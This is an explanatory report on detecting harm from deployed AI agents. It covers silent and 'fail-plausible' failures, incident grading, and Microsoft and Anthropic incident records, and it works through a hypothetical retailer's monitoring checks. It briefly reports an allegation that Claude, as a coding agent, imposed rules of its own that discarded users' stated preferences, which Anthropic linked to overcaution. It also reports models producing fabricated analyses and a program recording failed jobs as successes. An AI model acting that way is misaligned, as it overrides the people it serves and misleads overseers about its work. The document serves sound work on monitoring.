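# Detecting and classifying the harm that deployed AI agents cause

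## What does it mean to monitor an AI agent for harm?

An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund or changing an order. Companies usually monitor agents as they monitor other software, for errors, delays, outages and cost. Monitoring an agent for harm means finding out whether its work left anyone worse off, for example because a customer, a third party or the business itself lost money or privacy, or went without a service they had a right to. An agent can cause harm even when its software runs without a fault, so companies have to check for harm separately.

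Most current agents are built around a language model. The company deploying the agent gives the model standing instructions and a list of tools. When a customer writes in, the model picks a tool, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model then picks another tool or writes its answer. Some tools only look up information, but others change something, and a mistake with one of those can cost somebody money before anyone reads what the agent wrote.

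Agents increasingly use tools that change things. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly listed agent tools into those that read data, analyse it or act on the outside world, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Over the 16 months to February 2026, the share of usage going to tools that act rose from 27% to 65%. That figure may not hold for a retailer's agents, because software development accounts for 90% of the downloads. Most of the acting tools do medium-stakes work such as editing files, though some handle financial transactions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and identified 86 systems in production or pilot use, some serving hundreds of people a day and others millions.

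By late 2026 consumers had their own agents. In December OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can log in to a website with the customer's saved password, pay at the checkout and start a refund request with a shop, but the customer must approve each action. If the shop also uses an agent for refunds, the two programs could settle the request with no human involvement beyond the customer's approval. Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users within weeks of its September launch in the US and Canada. Shopping is its most common use, at an average of $200 a purchase, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. However, DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents, according to Financial Express'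 *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*.

### What a company can see of an agent's work

A session is one task or conversation that an agent handles, from the first request to the last action. The trace is the stored record of that session, including the messages, each call to the model or a tool, and the results. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does. Under its draft standard, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a trace holds details such as the operation, the type of any error and the amount of text the model processed. It includes the messages only if the company opts in, because they are likely to contain personal data. A company that does not opt in, and keeps no other copy of the conversation, can see that its agent answered a customer in seven seconds but cannot check whether the answer was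 right.

Monitoring products turn traces into numbers on a dashboard. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) lists the measures that commercial products offer: response time, the amount of text processed (which largely determines cost), whether traces completed, drift in behaviour over time, and scores from LLM judges. An LLM judge is a language model that reads an agent's traces or outputs and labels them, for example as harmful or harmless. All of these measures except the judges' scores track how the software runs, and what a judge measures depends on the question the company gives it.

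### One refused refund

A hypothetical retailer's customer-service agent handles 100,000 sessions a month and can issue refunds, change orders and read customer records. Staff cannot review every session, because at three minutes each that would take 5,000 hours a month, the full-time work of about thirty people.

A customer bought a coat for $80 on 20 November. The retailer normally accepts returns for 30 days, but customers can return anything bought in November or December until 31 January. On 8 January she asks for a refund. The model gets the purchase date from the order system and searches the retailer's help pages for the returns policy. The search finds the standard policy but misses the separate page about the extended period. The model calculates that 49 days have passed, compares that with 30, and replies politely, apologising that the return period has closed and offering other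 help. She closes the window without the $80 refund the retailer owes her.

The retailer's dashboard holds these values for the session:

| Indicator | This session | Level that triggers an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Failed model or tool calls | 0 | 1 or more |
| Time to the final reply | 7 seconds | Over 30 seconds |
| Cost of the model calls | 4 cents | Over 50 cents |
| Session reached a final reply | Yes | No |
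| Politeness, scored by an LLM judge | 5 out of 5 | Below 3 |

These numbers are all correct. The reply took seven seconds and was polite. But no row compares the decision with the policy that should have governed it. The agent also never called the refund tool, the one action that would have put things right, so there was no tool call that could fail. The refusal is a silent failure, meaning one that no automated indicator reports to a person in a form they can act on. It would still be a silent failure if the customer phoned the next day to complain, because the retailer would have learned of it from her and not from its monitoring.

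The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, gives a similar example in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), where an agent does not always take a shop's extended returns policy into account. A business is responsible for what its agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent, and a breach of consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The CMA tells firms to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers and check, among other things, that its refund decisions reflect differences in time limits.

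### Technical failure, wrong output, harm and incident

A wrong output or a harm can easily occur without the other, although people often use these words loosely for the same bad event. Treating them as the same causes no obvious problem in the coat session, because the agent gave a wrong answer that cost the customer $80.

A technical failure is a fault in the software or infrastructure, such as an error code, a timeout or an outage, whether or not it harms anyone. Suppose the order system times out, the agent's software tries again two seconds later, and the customer gets the right refund. The dashboard shows an error even though the customer was not harmed.

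A wrong output is an answer or action that does not fit the facts or the rules the agent should have applied. For example, the agent might tell another customer that the extended return period ends on 30 January, when it ends on the 31st. She returns her parcel on the 10th and gets her refund. Every call succeeded and she lost nothing, but the statement was false, and a customer who got the same answer on the 31st might have given up on a refund she was due.

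Harm can also occur when the software works and the output is correct. For example, a thief who has a customer's password might log in as her and ask where her last parcel went. The agent runs the identity check its instructions require, the thief passes, and the agent gives him her correct home address. An engineer checking the trace for bugs would find none, and a reviewer checking the answer for accuracy would pass it.

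A technical failure can lead to a poor output, which can in turn cause harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer-support agent that normally bases its advice on the customer's order history. When limits on the number of requests keep it from retrieving that history, it gives generic advice instead. Whether this poorer advice causes harm depends on what the customer does with it.

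An incident is an event, or a group of events with one cause, in which an agent caused harm or could have but did not. The second kind is a near miss, such as the wrong deadline above. Ezell and colleagues use "incident" only for events that directly or indirectly cause harm, and legal definitions differ from both. Grouping by cause matters because an agent can repeat the same mistake. If the missing policy page affected one session in 500, the retailer would have wrongly refused refunds to 200 customers in a month and kept $16,000 of their money, but this would count as one incident. One repair to the search would stop the refusals, although each customer would still need a refund.

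### From event to response

Cybersecurity teams have long had to turn many signals into a few decisions, so their procedure is a reasonable place to start. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes that procedure. Staff watch for events that may have bad consequences, analyse them, and declare an incident when an event meets criteria the organisation has already defined. They then confirm the report, estimate the incident's severity and urgency, decide its priority, and respond. All the example incidents in the document involve an attacker. The coat session has no attacker, so the retailer must write its own criteria, but it can keep the order of the steps: detection, declaring an incident, grading, response and review.

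Detection happens when someone at the retailer learns of the refusal. They might learn of it through an alert, a complaint or an audit of past sessions, each of which is a detection channel. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to give outsiders a way to report possible incidents and to take the reports seriously. For a retailer, this means having the complaints desk pass reports to the people who run the agent. This step is easy to overlook because a clerk can refund the $80 and apologise to the customer without telling anyone who could fix the search.

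An employee then has to decide whether this is an incident. The employee opens the trace, compares the purchase date with the returns policy, and sees that the agent applied the wrong rule. This is an incident if the retailer's criteria cover any customer who loses money through the agent's mistake. The employee could not have decided this from the dashboard, because the decision depends on what the agent said and on a policy page that the agent never retrieved.

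Grading gives the incident a severity level, which determines how quickly the retailer handles it and who does the work. Nelson and colleagues call this judgement of risk and priority perhaps the most critical decision point in the process. They advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive, because no organisation has enough staff to treat them all alike. The $80 at stake for the coat looks minor, but the grade should also depend on how many other customers met the same refusal, which the employee does not yet know.

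In the response, the retailer sends refund requests for November and December purchases to human staff, repairs the policy search, and looks for the other customers the agent turned away so it can pay them. In the review, it works out how the mistake arose, how long it lasted, and which check should have found it. Nelson and colleagues add that recovery now often takes weeks or months, so teams should often share lessons as soon as they find them instead of waiting for it to finish.

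Two errors can defeat this procedure: giving an incident the wrong grade, and never detecting the harm at all.

Suppose the employee records the coat case as an $80 loss to one customer, gives it the lowest level and closes it once she has her money. If the retailer's written rules require a higher level for a fault that may affect many customers, this is under-classification. The record looks complete, but the low level brings only a small response. Nobody searches for other refusals, and the agent keeps turning customers away until the extended period ends. Nelson and colleagues likewise warn that, in their own field, a superficial search for other targets leads a team to underestimate an incident, which can then continue indefinitely without the organisation's knowledge. Setting the level too high is also harmful, because it pulls engineers away from something worse.

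Grading severity correctly matters more when the grades automatically determine which findings people see. In a test of an agent that audits financial documents, using artificial data, Boston and colleagues used fixed rules to sort the monitoring system's findings by severity. The rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automated tracking. This greatly reduces the work for people if the severities are right. But if the retailer adopted such a system and its rules graded wrongful refusals as low severity, no employee would see them, even if the monitoring detected every one.

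If a harm goes undetected, the employee who would decide on it never sees it, so nobody grades it, responds to it or reviews it. Undetected harms also make the figures that managers use to judge the agent inaccurate. If nobody notices two hundred refusals, they are missing from the month's count of incidents. A manager who sees a count of zero may reasonably conclude that the agent is ready to handle larger refunds, but the count would be zero whether the agent had harmed nobody or the monitoring had missed every harm.

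## Why do technical monitors miss harm?

The coat customer lost $80 while every indicator on the retailer's dashboard looked normal. Engineers who run large computer systems knew a version of this problem long before language models, and they call it gray failure. A component works badly enough to hurt the people or programs that depend on it, while the software that should detect failures reports it as healthy. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) described examples from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and wrote that, in their experience, gray failure was behind most cloud incidents.

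Many failure detectors rely on a heartbeat, a short message that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. In one Azure case, a fault such as a driver bug caused severe network problems in some customers' virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software on a shared physical server. But the heartbeats took a different route. A program on the same server collected them locally and passed them to the manager that monitored the machines. Because the heartbeats kept arriving, the manager treated the machines as healthy, and no recovery began until a user reported the problem. In one recorded failure, the manager detected an outage only when the user rebooted the machine.

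Huang and colleagues define gray failure by comparing two views of the same system. A system suffers gray failure when at least one of its users observes that it is unhealthy while its own detector observes that it is healthy. The users can be people or other programs. Two views with two possible values give four cases:

| | Users notice no problem | A user notices a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector reports healthy** | No failure, or a minor hidden fault | Gray failure |
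| **Detector reports a fault** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Failure that both can see |

The retailer's dashboard has the same weakness as the heartbeat, because it checks that the agent replied but not whether the reply was right. However, the coat case does not fit the gray failure cell very well. People notice when their network connection dies, but the coat customer may well have believed the agent's polite explanation, which included a plausible number of days. If so, even though she lost $80, she belongs in the top left cell, where the table records no failure.

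Gray failures in computer systems also tend to become obvious eventually. Huang and colleagues describe a typical course in which a small fault, such as a program that slowly uses up memory, grows until the whole system goes down and the detector picks it up. An agent that follows a wrong returns policy doesn't use up anything, so it can refuse customers at the same rate for weeks without ever causing a crash that would reveal the error.

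Huang and colleagues propose measuring something closer to what users experience, for example by sending test messages between servers. They concede that a cloud provider cannot measure everything its customers see, because customers use the service in too many ways. The retailer is better placed because it wrote the returns policy and can, in principle, compare any refund decision with that policy.

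### How an error becomes a plausible answer

Conventional software that receives an error message instead of data will often stop or produce obviously broken output. A language model can write a fluent paragraph about the error message. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents this in a personal assistant that had been running on a single Mac since March 2026. Its roughly 40 scheduled jobs collect material, keep notes and send digests over messaging apps to its owner, Wu, who develops and operates it with the help of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic.

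One nightly job looks for themes across about 290 notes. It works in two stages: a language model first reads the notes and extracts what the system calls signals, and a second call to a model then turns the saved signals into an analysis. One night the job went wrong as follows:

1. A note contained a malformed character from a web page. The software failed halfway through writing its request to the model, so it sent an incomplete request.
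2. The program that passes requests to the models rejected this one and returned the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The job's logging function printed the error on the same output channel that the job used for its results. The script collecting the results could not tell them apart, and saved the error messages as signals.
4. The second stage asked a model to find themes in the saved signals. The model received a set of error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a real platform for sharing AI models, but the crisis was fictional.
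5. The system sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

Wu explains the fourth step by saying that trouble at a technology platform was the most probable story to build from the vocabulary of error codes. Every component worked as designed, all the tests passed, and no alarm went off. The most important repair was a three-character change that sent the log messages to a separate channel, where no later stage would read them as findings.

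Wu calls this kind of failure fail-plausible. A person gets a false signal that looks healthy, whereas in a gray failure the detector gets no useful signal. Most of the measures on a commercial dashboard would miss this failure, because the digest arrived on schedule and read well. The retailer could have the same problem if its order system returned the text of an error page and the agent politely told a customer, in seven seconds, that the shop had cancelled her order.

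Three other incidents in the same collection belong to this class. In one, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as if it were part of the conversation. Thirty-six minutes later the owner asked an unrelated question, and the model answered with instructions to give a system program access to the whole disk, which could have weakened the computer's security. In another, the model was given a list of recent research papers that matched the owner's project, and it announced a software release that had never happened. The material was true but did not indicate its source or purpose.

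In the remaining case, the deception came from a simple fallback program rather than a language model. When a call to a model failed, the program filled the weekly review with leftover headings and recorded the job as a success. The result looked good enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

### Twenty-two failures that the tests did not catch

Wu collected all 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, continued for a time while all automated indicators looked normal, and ended with a full written analysis. The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, even though the system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces of code) and 827 checks that the system as a whole followed its own rules.

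The 13-hour failure began when the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in a file whose name happened to be one that the underlying framework reserves for a special purpose. Once the file was no longer empty, the framework instructed the model to answer with a short code whenever nothing needed attention, and another component removed that code from outgoing messages. The owner kept writing to the assistant during those hours and received no reply, although each component was working as designed.

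In the 60-day failure, the Mac's security system blocked backups to an external disk. It also blocked some of the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the diagnosis software recorded as normal. An empty result can mean that there is nothing to find or that the tool couldn't search. A retailer's nightly search for wrongful refusals would likewise report zero every morning if it lost permission to read the order records.

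Because of a naming mismatch, 67 of the checks ran an empty program, which always passes, and they kept passing for months. Wu discovered this through a seeded test, which puts a known fault into the system to see whether monitoring reports it. A new check had failed to react to the fault it was supposed to catch. In another case, an evening digest failed on two consecutive days, and the owner received the alert "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The real cause was that a backup model provider's free allowance had run out, but three programs in a row had each dropped part of that explanation. This still counts as a silent failure, because the owner could not act on the alert.

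Tests also tend to share the mistakes of the code they test. One function looked for a file in three places, none of which was where the live system kept it. Its tests passed because the programmer had made the same wrong assumption when arranging the test files, and the component ran without its filter for five days.

In November 2026 Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking app Keeper, alleged that Claude, working as a coding agent, had added rules that discarded members' stated preferences about skin tone. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that he published a unit test in which the software removes a preference that a member had marked as very important. If the test treats the removal as correct, it passes only when the software discards the member's preference. An Anthropic employee denied that the model sabotages work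 and said some of the reports resembled "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it has set for itself.

People found most of Wu's silent failures (roughly 70%, a figure Wu calls qualitative) by reading what the assistant sent. They typically noticed that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. The owner eventually set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as an ordinary user would, with no programming allowed. These sessions continued to find more than the automated checks, which by then included a language model that reviewed the previous day's messages.

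Midway through the study, Wu checked whether the system's audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, could have caught that incident. The audit could not have fully prevented any of them, and could have given partial early warning of only two. In 12 of the 15 cases, it missed the problem because nobody had thought of that kind of problem. Checks added after the incidents would have stopped 13 of the 15 from recurring, entirely or in large part. Wu concludes that audits are good at preventing failures from recurring but poor at predicting new ones.

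The zero is weaker evidence against the audit than it seems, because Wu included an incident only if every automated indicator had stayed normal. An incident that the audit caught at once would never have been among the 15. For the same reason, the near-zero share that unit tests discovered cannot show how good the tests were overall. The reason for the misses is more informative than the count, because it shows that a company can run its existing checks perfectly and still have no check for what goes wrong.

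The evidence also comes from only one system on one computer, and any harm to people fell mostly on its owner. Wu and Claude sorted the incidents without an independent labeller, and Claude also drafted the paper. Failures that were still silent in June are missing, so the longest silence may be well over 60 days. Wu also warns that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner.

I would expect that figure to be lower for the retailer.

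The assistant's owner read everything it sent and knew what should be in it. No employee reads the retailer's 100,000 monthly sessions. Each customer sees only one and rarely knows the returns policy in detail.

### A loss with no error behind it

Most of Wu's incidents involved an error somewhere in the system that better logging could have revealed. A customer can also lose money when there is no error to log. In November 2022, while booking a flight after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduction afterwards. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that airline employees later told him Air Canada did not allow this.

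Air Canada refused the refund. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the airline admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading but argued that the same message had linked to the correct policy. The British Columbia tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, CTV News reported in *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

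The dispute was about a misleading answer, not a breakdown, so error counts and response times would probably have looked normal. The answer would even have passed a check that it linked to the right policy page. The employees who told Moffatt the real rule, like the retailer's complaints clerk, were better placed to spot the mistake, provided someone had asked them to report such mistakes.

### Users who noticed before the developer did

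Besides monitoring the health of the software, AI developers test the quality of the answers with evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a method for scoring the results. Evaluations can miss problems too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August.

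One of the bugs sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. On 5 August, when it began, it affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

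Anthropic wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A noisy evaluation can also easily miss a bug that affects only 0.8% of requests, because even if the bug spoils every one of those answers, the average score on a representative sample falls by less than one percentage point. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems.

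Seven months later it happened again, in a different part of the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a new round of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does, to make it faster. Its own tests had shown only slightly worse results. Users said the agent felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
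- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, but a broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop.

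The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. A test that runs a task without an hour's pause would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions even when employees tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and credited the users who had sent specific, reproducible examples. It has since said that more of its staff will use the exact version customers get.

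At least one customer, Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD, had measured the problem herself. She analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that the model was reasoning less deeply, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, which appeared more than a week before Anthropic's account. The head of Claude Code attributed the recent changes mainly to product choices, such as the new default and a less visible display of the model's reasoning. Laurenzo saw a decline from the start of the year, but the earliest change that Anthropic identified was in March. Another researcher questioned whether the benchmark results people were sharing were comparable. Complaints can be early and broadly right but wrong about the details, which is one reason companies find them easy to discount.

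The delay hurt the company's standing with its users. Fortune (2026) reported that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and some complained that the company had "gaslit" them about the problem. A retailer that relies on a fixed set of test conversations could lose customers in the same way if, for instance, all its tests involve purchases made in spring.

### What Microsoft's incident records can and cannot tell

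These cases show that monitors miss problems, but not how often. Two studies of Microsoft's internal records provide some numbers. Both cover cloud services before today's agents were common, and they count service incidents, many of them outages and delays, rather than harms to individual customers.

*Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) examined incidents from 306 services in 2022 and found that monitors had detected 96.7% of them. But *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which covered June 2020 to February 2024, found that customers and engineers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in a comparison group from other services.

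Chen and colleagues attribute the gap largely to immaturity. Almost half (45.9%) of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from ones built for other kinds of service. Their monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for other services. Differences in false alarms explain almost none of the gap. After removing false alarms at the rates the study gives, people still reported about 39% of incidents in generative AI services and 14% in the rest.

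Some of the gap arises because certain failures produce no error. Chen and colleagues closely studied a smaller set of severe generative AI incidents, and in 14.5% of these the service returned an invalid result without any error. Usually the quality of the answers had fallen, and in other cases a content filter had let harmful text through or blocked harmless text. Users often identified these incidents, since a monitor that counts failed requests does not detect them. The 14.5% applies only to severe incidents, which typically affected many customers, so a single wrong answer to one customer would be unlikely to appear in such records.

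The two studies also differ on ordinary services at Microsoft, where people reported 13.7% of incidents in one study and at most 3.3% in the other. The studies covered different years and selected incidents differently, so neither figure holds for Microsoft's monitoring in general. The share that people report also depends on how many alerts the monitors produce, because an alert counts as an incident that a monitor detected even if nobody investigates it. Ganatra and colleagues found that engineers at some services never investigated a large part of their incidents.

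A high share is therefore weak evidence that monitoring finds harm. What a company needs to know is its harm coverage, the share of all real harms in a period that monitoring detected, which statisticians call recall. Suppose the retailer's events for one month look like this:

| | Monitoring detected it | A person reported it | Nobody reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmed a customer** | 17 | 3 | 65 |
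| **Harmed nobody** | 80 | 0 | Not counted |

Monitoring detected 97 of the retailer's 100 recorded incidents, so a manager could truthfully report a share of 97%. But it detected only 17 of the 85 events that harmed a customer, so harm coverage is 20%. Most of the incidents it detected were timeouts and failed calls that hurt nobody.

The share can even move in the wrong direction. If the complaints desk stopped passing on reports, the share would rise from 97% to 100%. If the retailer made complaining easier and 30 more of the harmed customers came forward, it would drop to about 75%. Harm coverage would stay at 20% in both cases because the monitoring would not have changed. The retailer cannot calculate harm coverage from its incident records alone because the 65 are not in them. It has to estimate harm coverage by looking at sessions that nobody reported.

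Waiting for customers to report faults is also slow. Ganatra and colleagues found that incidents reported by customers took on average about 10.7 times as long to detect as those reported by monitors. If that ratio held for the retailer, a fault that a monitor would find in three days would take about 32 days to find through complaints. At 200 wrongful refusals a month, the fault would affect roughly 20 customers in three days and more than 200 in 32 days.

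To find out why monitors miss problems, Ganatra and colleagues also analysed 579 repairs that Microsoft teams had made to their monitoring after serious incidents. In 40.4% of the repairs, the necessary data existed but no monitor used it to look for the problem. In another 18.1% the data was missing or inadequate, and in 12.8% the monitor had faulty logic, such as a threshold that was too high. These are shares of repairs, not of all missed incidents, and the repairs include cases where a monitor reacted too late.

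Of the monitors that teams added, 45% checked for behaviour specific to one service, and 29% were general health checks on things like availability and delay. In services for work such as fraud detection, missing monitors accounted for more than 60% of the repairs, while data was almost never missing. The retailer has a similar problem with the coat. It already stores the purchase date, the agent's refusal and the extended returns policy, but nobody has written a check that combines them.

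## How can possible harms be turned into things to monitor?

Many organisations struggle to work out which checks to write. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published their document as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three online workshops in April and May 2025, whose attendance figures add up to 216, although the document also gives a total of over 250. The attendees included federal staff, academics, outside evaluators and companies that build or deploy AI. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' statements and extracts from the papers by theme, and the result was six categories of monitoring. The retailer examples here are additions:

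- Functionality: does the system still work as intended? For example, does the agent apply the right returns policy?
- Operational: does the infrastructure give consistent service, such as a reply within 30 seconds?
- Human factors: are the outputs good and the system transparent to the people who use it? For example, can customers tell why the agent refused them?
- Security: is the system open to attack or misuse, such as a thief talking the agent into a refund?
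- Compliance: does the system follow laws and standards, such as consumer law on refunds?
- Large-scale impacts: what wide effects does the system have? For example, does it serve some groups of customers worse than others?

These categories are a useful checklist, but they describe properties of a system rather than harms to people. The coat refusal fits at least three of them. If the retailer gave each category to a different team, each team could assume that another was monitoring refunds.

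Workshop attendees also named the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is easy to get. A company that starts from its dashboard will probably monitor response times because it already has them. Rao and colleagues collected opinions but tested no monitoring methods, and their attendees said trusted standards were lacking. A company can still build a workable procedure by starting from the harms and looking for each one in its business records.

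### From a list of harms to a list of checks

1. List the people the agent could harm, and how. Complaints, refunds, bank disputes, legal claims and past incidents supply real cases, including some from before the company had an agent, because human clerks also refuse valid refunds. These records hold only harms that somebody reported, so staff should also go through the agent's tools one at a time and work out what would happen if it used each one wrongly or failed to use it.
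2. For each harm, name the business record in which it would appear, how long after the session it would appear there, and who owns that record. The record is often outside the agent's software, for example in the payment ledger or at the complaints desk.
3. Join those records to the agent's sessions through an identifier that both contain, such as an order number.
4. Set an alert if someone has to act at once, and a scheduled review if not. Name the person who will receive it and what they should do. One workshop attendee said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring had found an anomaly.
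5. Mark the harms that have no signal and leave them on the list, so that nobody mistakes a count of zero for good news.

Complaints to outside organisations can add to the first step. The Better Business Bureau (BBB), a North American organisation that takes complaints about companies, received 22,351 complaints mentioning AI or automation in 2023 and 33,809 in 2025, according to KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* (2026). Many concerned online retail. The rise may only mean that more companies use automation, but common grievances, such as being unable to solve a problem or reach a person, belong on the retailer's list.

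The retailer's list might look like this, with invented delays:

| Harm | Where it would appear | Delay | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a valid refund | Order records, set against the agent's refusals | 1 day | Returns team | Nightly comparison with the returns policy |
| Wrong charge | Payment ledger, later bank disputes | Minutes, or weeks for a dispute | Finance | Alert when a charge differs from the order total |
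| Refund to someone with no right to it | Refund ledger and warehouse records | 2 to 4 weeks | Finance | Weekly list of refunds with no returned goods |
| Wrong change to an order | Order history and failed deliveries | Days | Warehouse | Daily review of failed deliveries that follow a change by the agent |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | Log of the customer records the agent opens | Seconds | Privacy officer | Block and alert if the record belongs to someone else |
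| False promise that binds the company | Conversation text, later complaints and legal claims | Weeks to years | Legal team | Weekly review of sessions with promises about money or deadlines |
| Customer gives up on a valid request | No record of the loss | May never appear | Nobody yet | **No direct signal** |
| Worse treatment of one group of customers | No single session or record | Months | Nobody yet | **No signal** |

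One harm can need several checks. The disclosure check would catch the agent opening the wrong customer's record, but it would miss a thief who logs in with a stolen password and asks for an address, because the login and the record belong to the same customer. To catch the thief, the retailer would need a separate check, such as an alert when someone logs in from a new device and asks where a parcel went.

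A false promise can take a very long time to come to light through a legal claim. In Moffatt's case against Air Canada, more than a year passed between the chatbot's answer and the tribunal's decision. An airline that relied on legal claims to find misleading answers could have kept giving that answer to other customers during that time.

In the last row, the harm exists only in the pattern across many sessions. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how incident reports could capture a harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one case. Suppose the agent refuses 6% of refund requests from fluent writers and 9% of those from customers writing in a second language. Each refusal might look defensible. The retailer would have to compare the two groups to find the difference, and it may not have the data.

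### Linking a session to what happened afterwards

The idea of judging an agent by its results is already familiar to developers. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point to newer test suites that examine the state in which an agent leaves a system, such as its database entries, as well as what the agent finally wrote. In live services, AI teams often tie traces to outcomes such as completed transactions, according to Gradient Flow's *Are Your AI Agents Flying Blind in Production?*

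A refund that the agent issues is easy to link to its session, because the refund tool writes the session number into the refund ledger. The retailer may have to add this number itself. Companies often build agents on ready-made software frameworks, and *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that current frameworks do not consistently generate the records companies need for monitoring.

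A refusal is harder to link because it leaves no entry in the ledger. If analysts start from the ledger and look up the session behind each refund, they will never come across the coat customer. They have to start from the requests and keep the ones that have no matching refund. To make this possible, the agent's software can save a short decision record each time a customer asks for a refund, with the session number, the order number, the decision and the reason. A program then runs each night:

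1. It selects the requests that the agent refused because the return period had ended.
2. It uses the order number to fetch the purchase date.
3. It calculates the last valid return date, which is 31 January for anything bought in November or December and 30 days after purchase for everything else.
4. It lists every refusal where the customer asked on or before that date.

The coat customer's refusal would be on the list the next morning, three weeks before the extended period ended.

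The program needs its own copy of the returns rules. If it looked up the policy through the same search as the agent, it would miss the same page and approve the agent's refusal. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a guide by the company's reliability engineers, similarly recommends measuring correctness by taking a sample of inputs and calculating the right outputs with a method separate from the system.

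This link can still be missing. If a customer writes "the coat doesn't fit, what can I do?", the agent may answer without treating this as a refund request, and the software will save no decision record. An LLM judge could search the traces for such requests. Complaints by phone are also hard to match because the clerk has no session number, but the clerk can record the order number, and an analyst can look for recent sessions about that order. Some complaints will match several sessions and others none. The retailer should track the share of complaints it cannot match and watch for a rise, because it cannot use those complaints to learn about the agent.

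### A check can exist and never fire

A row that lists a check in its last column shows that the retailer has planned for a harm, but not that the check works. Suppose the disclosure check compares the logged-in customer's number with the number on the record the agent opened, and raises an alert when they differ. After a software update, the log stores the logged-in customer's number in both fields, so the numbers always match and the alert never fires. After a year without alerts, the retailer could not tell whether the check had broken or the agent had disclosed nothing.

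Other checks fail for more ordinary reasons, such as someone setting a threshold too high or the weekly list going to an employee who has left. The retailer could add a column for the date each check last caught a real case or a seeded test. If a check has no date, the retailer has no evidence that it works.

The table also contains only the harms that somebody thought of, so it will have the same kind of gaps as the audit in Wu's study.

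### Measuring how often the agent gets it right

An alert reports one event, but managers also need to know whether a harm is becoming more common. Google's engineers use a service-level indicator (SLI) for this. It measures the level of service users receive, and Google generally recommends calculating it as good events divided by total events. A service-level objective (SLO) is the target for that number. The gap between the objective and 100% is the error budget, the amount of failure the company accepts over a set period before it must prioritize repairs.

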